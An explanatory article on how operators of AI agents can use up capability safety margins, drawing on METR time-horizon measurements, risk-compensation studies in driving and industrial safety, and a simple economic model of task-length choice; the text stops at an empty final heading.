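# Are deployed AI systems pushed to the limits of what they can reliably do?

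## What is a capability margin, and how can it be used up?

A capability margin is the gap between what an AI system can reliably do and what a particular use requires. Spare capability protects against error roughly the way spare strength protects a bridge. A margin can arise unplanned, for instance when a developer releases a stronger model and customers use it for the same work as before. If those customers respond to the stronger model by giving it harder jobs or checking its work less, they can use up the margin without deciding to.

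One example is a coding agent, a language model joined to software that lets it read files, write code and run programs over many steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on software tasks, each rated by the time skilled people need for it. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes a person 9 minutes. Writing a script that converts data between two formats, when the rules must be worked out from examples, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a program that replays past trades, by rewriting parts of it for graphics processors, takes 8 hours.

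Suppose an agent is reliable on jobs like the conversion script, and a company gives it only jobs like the nine-minute bug. The company has a wide margin, because the agent can still do a job that turns out to be three times as hard as it looked. If the company likes the results and moves on to eight-hour jobs, it loses that margin even though the agent hasn't changed.

### Rated capability and the safety factor

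A system's rated capability is what testers have shown it can do, at a stated success rate and under stated conditions. The operator is the company or person that builds a product on an AI model or deploys it, and sets its permissions. The user is the person who gives the deployed system its tasks. A programmer who installs an agent on her own computer and decides which files it may read or change is both operator and user. Together, the operator and user set the working point, which is the combination of task difficulty, supervision and access at which the system runs.

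Engineers express a margin as a safety factor, which is the rated load divided by the applied load. A rope rated for 1,000 kilograms that lifts 200 has a safety factor of 5. A factor below 1 is an overload. If we measure load by task length, the agent above has a factor of about 6 on the nine-minute bug (56/9) and about 0.12 on the eight-hour job (56/480).

The comparison is only partly sound. A rope in good condition lifts a load below its rating practically every time, whereas an agent's rating already includes a failure rate. Mature branches of engineering have also settled how large the safety factor must be. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) observe in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* that a safety engineer in such a field may only have to look up a threshold in a technical standard approved by the legislator. Engineers can't do this for general-purpose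 AI, meaning models that can perform a broad range of distinct tasks.

In their catalogue for people who draft AI safety standards, the same authors define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and a risk management measure as anything designed to lower that risk. A margin of safety is such a measure if somebody keeps it on purpose. For example, an operator could commit to running an agent only on tasks a third as long as its rating allows. The authors also count the inadequacies of these measures as possible sources of risk. One inadequacy of a margin is that nothing in the system holds it in place, so it lasts only as long as the working point stays where it is.

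### Four ways of using a margin up

The most obvious way to use up a margin is to assign harder or longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness", with factors such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. An operator who keeps every job at one hour but moves from tidy tasks to messy ones therefore also uses up some of the margin.

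Less supervision has the same effect, even if the tasks don't change. If an agent fails 20 jobs in every 100, and a reviewer catches and fixes 90% of those failures, 2 jobs in 100 still go out wrong. If the operator drops the review, all 20 do.

An operator can also use up the margin by keeping the reviewer but giving her more work than she can check. Suppose she can check 20 jobs a day and the agent produces 20. On average, 0.4 bad jobs a day get past her, or 2% of the total. If the agent's output rises to 100 jobs and she still checks only 20, an average of 16.4 bad jobs a day get through, or about 16%, even though the rules are no looser and the tasks are no harder.

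Wider access makes an AI system's failures more severe more than it makes them more likely. An agent may make the same mistakes equally often in a draft copy of a database and in the live one, but only those in the live one reach customers. Moving a system to a new setting can make its rating inapplicable. Carmakers design a driver-assistance system for certain roads and speeds, which they call its operating domain. A rating based on software tasks also has a domain, even if nobody has written it down.

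Deliberate misuse is a separate problem, because it causes harm when the system succeeds, as when someone uses a coding agent to attack a bank's computers. A used-up margin causes harm when the system fails at tasks that everyone involved wanted done well. A system can also be overloaded without having used up a margin. If an operator launches an agent rated for one-hour jobs straight into week-long projects, there was never any margin to use up. A high failure rate alone therefore doesn't show that people have used up a product's margin. Showing that requires comparing the working point at two times, or before and after an improvement in the system, and finding that the demands grew along with the capability.

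### Why an AI system has no single rated load

Kilograms suit ropes because every load has a weight. AI tasks have no such common unit, and the nearest thing to one is the time horizon, a measure from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley to which Kwa and most of his co-authors belonged. METR pays professionals to attempt each task in a collection, takes the geometric mean of the successful times, runs each AI agent several times on each task, and fits a curve of success against the logarithm of human time. In a research note of March 2026 on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) sets out the curve in a form equivalent to

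p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the curve crosses one half), and β governs how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at any other success rate p is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, measured by the time a person needs, not how long the agent works. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

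The value of h comes from a particular kind of work, mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so it can't be read as a rated load for all tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and operating computers through their ordinary interfaces. METR found that horizons in those fields grew at similar exponential rates but differed in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

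The number also depends on whose time is measured. METR's timings are for capable newcomers who know little about the project. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some of METR's own internal software fixes, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' success matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A company that rates jobs by how long its own staff take could overestimate its safety factor by that much, because half an hour of a maintainer's work may count as two and a half to nine hours on METR's scale.

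Even within software, a tenfold increase in the time a task takes a human does not always add the same amount of difficulty for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks using a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better than a straight line did. They found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An operator who confines an agent with a 30-minute horizon to 3-minute tasks has a nominal safety factor of 10, but the agent may be only slightly more reliable on those tasks than on 30-minute ones.

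An average margin can also hide large differences between tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian see the same pattern across the whole data set: 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. If a user's task is one the agent always fails, neither an average margin nor a second attempt will help.

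### The constant-failure-rate formula and its poor fit

The simplest account of how success falls with length comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. He supposed that a long task is a chain of steps, that failing any one step fails the whole, and that the chance of failure is the same in every minute of human time. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope, with the 50% horizon as the half-life:

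p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent therefore succeeds with probability p on tasks of length t = h × log₂(1/p), where h is its 50% horizon. For 80% success this length is 0.32h, and for 99% it is 0.0145h, about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. If the 56-minute rating of the agent in the opening example means 80% success, the formula gives it about a 96% chance of success on the nine-minute bug and about 15% on the eight-hour job.

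The formula can be tested by measuring a model's time horizon at two success rates. It came close for Ord's own example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (a 2025 model from the AI company Anthropic), but has done worse since. On its older task suite, METR measured Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's March note gives 11 hours 59 minutes at 50% and implies about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Its 80% horizon, 3 hours 6 minutes, comes from Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, a weaker source than METR.

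| Model | 50% horizon (minutes) | 80% horizon by the formula | 80% horizon in METR's fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 19 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 93 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 | 231 | about 70 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 960 | at least 309 | 186 |

The Mythos row needs particular care because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR had already acknowledged in its February progress report that even its enlarged task suite was nearly saturated (METR, 2026). As of October 2026, Mythos was still the last model on the chart (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

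Some of the shortfall in the table is probably an artefact of the fitted curve. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and METR's curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR tried changing the Opus 4.6 data so that every task under 15 minutes was a success. The altered agent is strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. METR also tried correcting for noise in the human times and giving all models the same slope, which put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 7 hours 51 minutes and its 80% horizon at 1 hour 30 minutes. The formula would predict an 80% horizon of about 2 hours 32 minutes, so the corrections narrow the gap but don't close it.

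Ord has since given up the constant rate, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a more flexible survival curve, the Weibull, p(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k), in which λ sets the time scale. When k equals 1, this is the constant-rate formula. When k is below 1, the rate of failure falls as a task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k for AI agents cluster around 0.6. At that value, the constant-rate formula underestimates success on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and overestimates it on shorter ones. The overestimate is the more worrying error for anyone who keeps a margin, because they are working on the shorter tasks.

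It is less certain whether agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the same curve can arise if each task has its own constant failure rate and some tasks are harder than others. Runs on the hard tasks tend to fail early, so the remaining runs are increasingly on easier tasks and the overall failure rate falls. Zhao used repeated runs of the same task to separate the two explanations and found no model with a demonstrably falling rate. For five leading models in METR's older data, the runs suggest a rising one. That result rests on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and in the newer data it depends on how METR obtained the human times. It also comes from a single-author preprint for which AI assistants did much of the mathematics and code. The distinction would still matter to an operator.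 Splitting work into shorter pieces with a check after each should help if errors accumulate within a task, but if tasks only differ in difficulty, it would be better to learn which kinds the agent can do.

Neither explanation gives a trustworthy figure for very high reliability. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and that the data do not favor either curve. He calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

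A margin therefore exists only relative to a required success rate. For Opus 4.5 on software tasks that take a person 20 minutes, the safety factor is about 14 (289/20) if the operator needs only 50% success, and 1.35 at 80%. At 99%, the constant-rate formula gives a horizon of about 4 minutes, and METR's curve, drawn through the same two measurements, gives about 7 seconds. Both are shorter than the task, so no margin remains. Supervision also affects the margin, because it lowers the success rate the agent itself must reach. If a reviewer catches and fixes nine in ten failures, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time produces work that is right 98% of the time. Without the reviewer, the agent has to reach 98% alone, and even the more optimistic constant-rate formula puts its horizon at that rate at about 8 minutes.

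## Why might people use up a safety margin?

Companies that deploy an improved AI model can keep the wider safety margin or use it up, and people faced the same choice with older technologies. Studies of soldiers, pilots and ships' crews suggest that organizations use most improvements to get more output. Studies of drivers test whether people take more risk when they feel better protected, which is called risk compensation. The driving studies are stronger evidence because some of them measured how much of the margin people used up.

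### The law of stretched systems

In *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, Woods (2002) drew on field studies of people working with complex machines to state what he called the law of stretched systems. He wrote that "every system is stretched to operate at its capacity" and that people use any improvement to work faster and more intensely. Suppose a hospital buys a scanner that takes 10 minutes per patient instead of 20. If it keeps the same number of appointments, the staff gain time to repeat a poor scan or check a patient's records. The law implies that the hospital will book more patients instead.

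Woods's main example comes from a history of the Gulf War by Cordesman and Wagner. Designers meant much of the equipment to reduce fatigue and simplify the operators' tasks, but commanders used it to ask more of the operators, and some systems ended up requiring exceptional skill and endurance. Woods removed the military terms from the passage and argued that it could just as well describe health care or air traffic control.

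The law is about the pace of work, not the number of accidents. A hospital that doubles its appointments may not harm a larger share of its patients, but its staff no longer have the spare time in which they might have caught a mistake.

### Rasmussen's boundary model

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the industrial risk researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a mechanism for this kind of drift. He pictured an organization's way of working as a point that moves within three boundaries. If it crosses the economic boundary, the organization goes bankrupt. If it crosses the workload boundary, the staff have more to do than they will accept. Crossing the third boundary, functionally acceptable performance, can cause an accident.

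Staff constantly vary how they do a job, and Rasmussen compares these variations to the random motion of molecules in a gas. Managers want lower costs, which pushes work away from the economic boundary, and staff look for ways to save effort, which pushes it away from the workload boundary. Both pressures move work toward the boundary of acceptable performance, even if nobody wants more risk.

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel described a similar choice within a single task, which he named the efficiency–thoroughness trade-off in 2009. People under pressure to produce spend less of their limited time on preparation and checking. This shortcut usually turns out fine, so they keep taking it, but after an accident it looks like an obvious mistake. A programmer makes this trade-off when they skim a coding agent's changes because a deadline is near.

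Managers can see bankruptcy approaching in the accounts, and staff can feel overwork. The safety boundary is much harder to see because, according to Rasmussen, hazardous systems have several layers of protection. If somebody drops one layer, the others still prevent an accident, so nothing visible happens.

Suppose a machine develops a dangerous fault ten times a year, and two independent checks each catch nine faults in ten. On average, one fault in a hundred gets past both checks, which means one accident every ten years. If the crew stops doing one of the checks, the average rises to one accident a year. Yet the crew still has about a 60% chance of getting through the next six months without an accident. During those months the remaining check catches most of the faults, and the crew may take each near miss as proof that the protections work.

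Where the boundary lies also depends on what other people are doing. Rasmussen traced the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge to decisions in several organizations and departments. The shipyard had added equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and the ferry carried too many passengers, all of which made it less stable. Operations managers put the crew under time pressure, and the berth at Zeebrugge required a different docking procedure. Each decision made sense to the people who made it, but none of them could see how much of the shared margin the others had already used.

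A long run without accidents can also change people's beliefs about where the boundary lies. *The Operations Gradient*, Brooker's summary for software engineers of Rasmussen's model, reports the safety researcher Richard Cook's argument that repeated success persuades people that their margin is too conservative and that they could use some of it.

The evidence for Rasmussen's model has a selection problem because he relied on reports of major accidents, including Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl. Such reports leave out organizations that kept their margin, or that drifted for a while and then recovered. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned his account into a computer simulation that reproduced the drift. This suggests that the mechanism is coherent, but a simulation built on Rasmussen's assumptions can't show that those assumptions hold in real organizations.

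### Measuring how much of a margin people use

"People use up safety margins" can mean that they use part of a margin, all of it, or more than all of it, so that they end up less safe than before. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, separates these claims with a simple formula:

actual safety gain = (1 + f) × expected safety gain

The expected gain is the reduction in harm that engineers predict, assuming nobody changes their behavior. The number f is the effect of people's response, as a fraction of that gain. Suppose engineers expect better brakes to cut crashes by 10%. If f is −0.4, drivers use up 40% of the gain and crashes fall by 6%. If f is −1, crashes don't fall at all. If f is −1.5, crashes rise by 5%.

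| Value of f | What happens to the margin | Examples that Evans gives |
|---|---|---|
| About 0 | People leave it alone | Hidden beams in car doors, compulsory seat belts |
| Between −1 and 0 | People use part of it | Studded tires, anti-lock brakes |
| −1 | People use all of it | Compulsory vehicle inspection, driver education |
| Below −1 | People use more than all of it | Painted pedestrian crosswalks |

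Evans put vehicle inspection and driver education at −1 because studies had found no sign that they improved safety. But these measures may never have created a safety margin, so they are weak evidence that people use one up.

Evans and Herman came close to measuring f directly in 1976. They asked drivers waiting at a crossing to judge the last moment at which they would pull out in front of an approaching car. The experimenters could switch the waiting car between normal and restricted acceleration. Normal acceleration gave the drivers an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin, and they used up about three quarters of it by accepting gaps 0.37 seconds shorter. In the same year, a Swedish study by Rumar and colleagues found that cars with studded tires took a curve faster than cars without them, but not by enough to cancel the extra grip, so they were still less likely to skid.

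The clearest case of people using up more than the whole safety margin comes from a five-year study of crosswalks by Herms (1972). Drivers hit 177 pedestrians in 400 painted crosswalks and 31 in 400 unpainted ones. More people used the painted crosswalks, but the rate per pedestrian was still about twice as high. Evans attributes this to the paint making pedestrians feel safe without making drivers more careful. If so, the pedestrians were relying on a margin that hardly existed.

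Economic theory allows for all of these outcomes. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) adapts a framework from earlier economists in which a driver weighs safety against "driving intensity", which includes speeding, following closely and taking risks at intersections. An airbag makes an injury less likely at any given speed, so the driver can go faster at the same risk of injury. She may keep the whole gain as safety or give up some or all of it to drive faster. She may even speed up so much that she ends up less safe than before. The theory can't predict which outcome a driver will choose.

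### Peltzman's study of car safety rules

The best-known claim that people use up a whole safety margin comes from the economist Sam Peltzman. In the 1960s the US government required new cars to have several safety features, including seat belts for all occupants and energy-absorbing steering columns (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Peltzman concluded that the offsets to this gain were "virtually complete". Where engineers expected the devices to cut deaths from 120 to 100, he found that deaths had stayed near 120.

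His time-series data suggested that the rules saved some car occupants' lives but led to more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents, as we would expect if better-protected drivers took more risks. However, his account also included a second offset. People would have wanted safer cars even without the rules, so part of the gain would have come anyway. A complete offset in his sense therefore doesn't mean that drivers used up the whole margin. *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), a longer monograph published that December, draws a milder conclusion about drivers, that the evidence is broadly consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking".

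Other researchers soon disputed the result. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that it rested on trends in published death totals, while several other studies had found that seat belts and the new designs substantially reduced occupant deaths in crashes. Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, then used records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, controlling for vehicle type and age. Regulated cars had substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile. They were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and bicyclists, whereas Peltzman's account predicts more. Robertson estimated that regulation had prevented about 37,000 deaths in total.

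Economists who re-examined the kind of data Peltzman used also found a smaller offset. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated his basic model with a richer data set and found little or no evidence of offsetting behavior. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it.

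Winston and colleagues identify a flaw that could affect many studies on both sides. If careful drivers are the first to buy safer cars, researchers may credit the car with preventing accidents that the driver would have avoided anyway. To correct for this, they followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, of whom 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with anti-lock brakes. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have both devices. After allowing for this, they found that neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and they inferred that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

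That inference goes further than the data. Winston and colleagues couldn't observe how fast anybody drove. Their sample also contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse, so even if airbags had reduced that number by a fifth, the difference would have been about three accidents. The airbag result also fits poorly with faster driving. An airbag can reduce injuries but can't prevent a collision, so if drivers with airbags took more risks, they should have had more collisions, but the study found no significant increase.

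### Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis

A German research team tested risk homeostasis, the psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory that people adjust their behavior until the risk they perceive returns to a fixed level. The team randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers cabs with or without anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard. Random assignment meant that careful drivers could not skew the results by choosing the cabs with better brakes. If the theory were right, the better brakes would bring no lasting reduction in accidents.

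The team's report, *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, covers accidents from 1981 to 1983 and measurements of driving behavior and attitudes from 1985 and 1986. It identifies six ways in which drivers offset the benefit of the brakes, such as paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how safe they were in certain conditions. According to Evans's summary of the crash results, some types of crash became less common with anti-lock brakes and others more common, but the total did not change. On snow and ice, drivers seemed to relax their caution more than the better brakes justified.

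The taxi drivers used up the whole margin if we count only the number of crashes. But the crashes their behavior added were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented, so Evans judges that the brakes still reduced harm, though by less than engineers had expected.

A smaller study by the US road-safety agency NHTSA found no significant difference in speed, acceleration, following distance or lane changes between driving with anti-lock brakes and driving with conventional ones. Each driver used one of six instrumented cars for two months, one month with each type of brakes. One month may be too short for habits to change, and the study was small. Ordinary drivers also have less to gain from a faster trip than taxi drivers, whose income depends on how many trips they make.

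A safety feature can have disappointing results even if drivers don't take more risks, because some of them may never get the extra margin. TRL, a British transport research organization, found that women and older men had more accidents in cars with anti-lock brakes. It suggested that the design kept many drivers from benefiting, perhaps because younger men are physically better able to operate the brakes.

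The evidence best supports the claim that people often use up part of a safety margin. Gap acceptance, studded tires and the harm done in the Munich crashes all fit this claim. Peltzman's claim of a complete offset has not held up well, and the crosswalks are an unusual case because the paint gave so little protection.

### Margins that last

These results count against the law of stretched systems, read literally. If every system ran at its capacity, drivers with studded tires would have sped up until they were as likely to skid as everyone else. Defenders of the law could reply that a system's capacity is whatever pace people choose to work at, but then no observation could contradict the law. A fair before-and-after test needs a measure of capacity that doesn't depend on how heavily the system is used, and a set of improvements that weren't chosen for their bad outcomes. Woods's examples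 don't meet these conditions, and they come from fields such as war and aviation, where the pressure for output is intense. They support the weaker claim that people tend to use up spare capacity when they are under such pressure.

People don't use up every safety margin. Evans argues that drivers can't react to the steel beams inside car doors because most don't know the beams exist. Field observations and a test-track experiment also found no systematic difference in how people drove with and without seat belts, and Evans places f for compulsory belts between −0.1 and 0.2. This is harder to explain, since drivers have to fasten a belt on every trip and so know about it. Similarly, Schleinitz (2018) recorded the ordinary trips of 76 cyclists and found that wearing a helmet played no significant role in how fast they rode.

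A possible reason, according to Rasmussen, is that people adapt to how a machine handles, not to an abstract estimate of risk. Better brakes and tires change how a car responds on every trip, whereas a seat belt or a helmet makes a noticeable difference only in a crash.

Another way to protect a margin is to withhold authority over it from the people who would gain from using it, as with elevators and buildings. An elevator's posted load limit is well below the load that would break its ropes, and many elevators won't move when a sensor detects too much weight. A passenger who squeezes in saves a minute or two, but can't choose to use the strength above the limit. A building owner who wants to add a floor usually needs an engineer's calculation and a permit. Officials can lower the required safety factor when materials improve, but they have to do it openly and for every building at once.

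Organizations can sometimes work very hard and stay reliable. Rasmussen describes field research by a Berkeley group, which found that aircraft carrier crews reorganized themselves when the tempo of operations rose. The crews added protection by having several people cover the same function, so that one could catch another's error.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the engineer Nancy Leveson's more cautious version of Rasmussen's claim to AI. Leveson holds that systems tend to move toward higher risk, but that good design can prevent this and early warning signs can reveal it.

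Rasmussen doubted that a wider margin was the best remedy. He expected people to adapt to it, and worried that some redesigns would leave them less room to recover once they lost control. He preferred to show people where the boundary is and let them practice near it. He argued that working close to a known boundary may be safer than relying on a large official margin that shrinks unpredictably.

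### Four conditions that favor erosion

The cases above suggest that people are most likely to use up a margin when four conditions hold.

**People can notice the margin in ordinary use.** Drivers can feel that their brakes have improved, and might drive faster as a result, but they can't feel a protective beam inside the door. People can also become more careful when a danger is obvious. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, planners expected the roads to be less safe for a while, but traffic deaths fell substantially. Users can easily notice an AI agent's spare capability because they see it finish their usual tasks quickly and well, but they can't see how often it would fail on the harder tasks they might try next.

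**People gain from using the margin.** Rasmussen's two pressures push people toward the boundary only if moving closer saves somebody money or effort. Taxi drivers earn more by driving faster, but passengers gain almost nothing by overloading an elevator. A company using a coding agent gains each time it hands over a harder task or cancels an hour of review.

**Failures are rare or delayed.** People who use up a margin benefit at once but may not see the harm for months. Even a long record of success is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If an agent completes 100 jobs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, because an agent with that rate has roughly a 5% chance of producing such a record. An operator who then stops reviewing its work and runs 1,000 similar jobs could face about 30 failures. Frequent small failures would give an earlier warning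 if somebody recorded them.

**Other people would suffer the harm.** A driver has less reason to limit the risks she takes when a pedestrian, rather than she herself, would be injured. The evidence for this condition is the weakest of the four, because Peltzman's finding of extra pedestrian deaths conflicts with Robertson's vehicle records. The incentive is still clear when an online shop lets an agent change its live customer database without review. The shop gets new features sooner, and if the agent makes a mistake, much of the harm falls on customers who had no say in how closely its work was checked.

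## When does it pay to work at a system's limit?

A programmer may give an agent tasks at the limit of what it can reliably do, even if she bears the consequences of every mistake herself, because longer tasks are worth more to her. A simple mathematical model can show when that choice is worthwhile. The model is an illustration with numbers picked for convenience, not evidence of what real users do.

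The programmer chooses a task length t, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. The agent's chance of success follows the constant-failure-rate formula, 2^(−t/h), where h is its 50% horizon. The algebra is easier if we write the same formula as

p = e^(−rt), with r = ln 2 / h ≈ 0.693/h

A successful task is worth v per hour of its length, so a four-hour task done right is worth 4v. She runs one task at a time and wants the highest expected value from each. An article on accident costs in the Cato Institute's archive gives the economist's rule that people pursue a risky activity until its marginal benefit equals its marginal accident cost. By this rule, she lengthens the task until the expected loss from making it slightly longer equals the expected gain.

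### Case 1: failure costs nothing

Suppose a failed attempt costs her nothing beyond the work she didn't get. Her expected value is

v × t × e^(−rt)

Each extra hour raises the value of a success by a fraction 1/t and lowers the chance of success by a fraction r. She stops where the two are equal, so t = 1/r = 1.44h. At that length, the chance of success is e^(−rt) = e^(−1), or about 37%, whatever h is.

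With a 5-hour horizon, she chooses 7.2-hour tasks, and 63% of them fail. If the horizon doubles to 10 hours, the agent could complete 61% of those same tasks, but she moves to 14.4-hour tasks, and 63% still fail. In Evans's terms, f is −1, because she uses up the whole gain in reliability. She switches because the longer tasks give her an average of 5.3 hours' worth of finished work per attempt, compared with 4.4 if she kept the old ones.

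### Case 2: every failure costs the same

Now suppose each failure costs a fixed amount c, however long the task was. For example, a failed run might crash a test server that always takes an afternoon to restore. Her expected value becomes

vtp − c(1 − p) = (vt + c)p − c

An extra hour adds vp to this and takes away r(vt + c)p. Setting the two equal gives v = r(vt + c), and so

t = 1/r − c/v

The table shows her choices if a failure costs as much as five hours of successful work is worth.

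| 50% horizon | Task length she chooses | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | none | – |
| 5 hours | 2.2 hours | 74% |
| 10 hours | 9.4 hours | 52% |
| 20 hours | 23.9 hours | 44% |

With a 3-hour horizon, no task is worth the risk. With a 5-hour horizon she is careful, because the loss from a crash is large compared with the value of a short task. As tasks get longer, the same loss matters less, and her success rate falls toward the 37% of case 1. Doubling the horizon from 5 to 10 hours therefore lowers her success rate.

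Whether this is less safe depends on whether we count failures or hours of lost work. To get through 100 hours of work, she needs about 45 of the short tasks, of which 12 fail, or about 11 of the longer ones, of which 5 fail. With the longer tasks, she restores the server less often but loses 48 hours of attempted work instead of 26.

### Case 3: bigger tasks fail more expensively

Many failures cost more when the task is bigger. If an agent is converting customer records, a longer job touches more records and can damage more of them. Suppose a failure costs k times what the task would have been worth. The expected value is

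vtp − kvt(1 − p) = vt[(1 + k)p − k]

Making the task slightly longer gains her the amount in square brackets, and loses her (1 + k)prt through the lower chance of success. She stops where these are equal:

p(1 − rt) = k/(1 + k)

Because rt = −ln p, this becomes p(1 + ln p) = k/(1 + k). The horizon does not appear in this equation, so her chosen success rate depends only on k. It is about 73% for k = 1 and 95% for k = 9. With a 10-hour horizon, she would choose tasks of about 4.5 hours for k = 1 and 45 minutes for k = 9. With a better agent, users take on longer tasks at the same failure rate, as in case 1, but those whose mistakes are more serious keep a wider margin however good the agent is.

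People seem to distinguish between mistakes in roughly this way. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students used one general-purpose agent for several tasks and rated how much they wanted to approve its actions. The average rating was 4.65 for an email task, where the agent could take actions they couldn't undo, and 2.50 for a recommendation they were free to reject. These are stated preferences, and students might still approve requests without checking them if an agent asked often enough.

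### When other people bear the cost

The programmer's choice depends on k, the cost of a failure relative to the task's value, but she counts only the part of that cost that she bears. Suppose a failure costs nine times the task's value, and she bears one ninth of that while customers bear the rest. She acts as if k were 1 and chooses a 73% success rate, when 95% would be best for everyone together.

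With a 10-hour horizon, each task gains her about 2.1 hours' worth of work on average and costs the customers 9.8. If she had to pay for everything, she would choose the 45-minute tasks, and the average gain would be about 0.4 hours' worth with no loss to anyone else. Doubling the horizon doubles the customers' loss per task, because she picks tasks twice as long and fails just as often. (A cap on the agent's capability would shorten her tasks without changing how often they fail.)

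*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyzes a similar conflict inside a workplace. In its model, a worker with a fixed task decides whether to do it herself or hand it to an AI system, and how hard to check the result. In the main numerical example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to her and 26 to her institution.

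A better AI can leave an institution worse off even when nobody makes a mistake. In one example, a worker can't spot the AI's errors and spends effort worth 1 on each task. Delegating would save her that effort, but she would lose 1.4 because her success rate would fall by 10 points, so she does the task herself. If the AI improves to 70%, she would lose only 0.7, so she delegates without checking. The institution then loses 1.3 from the lower success rate and gains only 0.3 from her saved effort, because it counts 30% of that effort as its own. Huang and colleagues find that the same improvement helps the institution with some other workers, and that workers who are good at checking the AI are the most likely to gain from having AI at all.

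The paper also shows how to set the model's values from real data, using a clinician who diagnosed 38 cases with and without AI. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% when using AI, but spent about a third less time per case with AI. The AI alone matched the experts in 36.8% of cases. These results fit the model, but data from one clinician aren't enough to test it.

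### Case 4: the work runs out

A user can't choose longer tasks if there aren't any. Suppose no task is longer than T, either because the job is naturally small or because a rule forbids more. Once the user would like to go beyond T, she stays at T, and the chance of success is

p = 2^(−T/h)

The success rate on two-hour tasks rises with the horizon h, from 76% at 5 hours to 87% at 10 hours and 93% at 20. The margin remains because she has no way to use it for longer work.

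A careful user reaches the limit on task length later. If failure carries no penalty, a two-hour limit starts to restrict a user's choice of tasks once the horizon passes 1.4 hours. If the penalty k is 9, she prefers tasks shorter than two hours until the horizon reaches about 27 hours, and her success rate stays at 95% until then.

Very high reliability could still take a while to reach, even on tasks that never change. By Ord's formula, raising success on the same task from 50% to 99% requires a time horizon about 70 times as long. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had recently grown about sixfold in nine months. At that pace, a 70-fold increase would take around 21 months, if the formula held at such high success rates.

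### What the model leaves out

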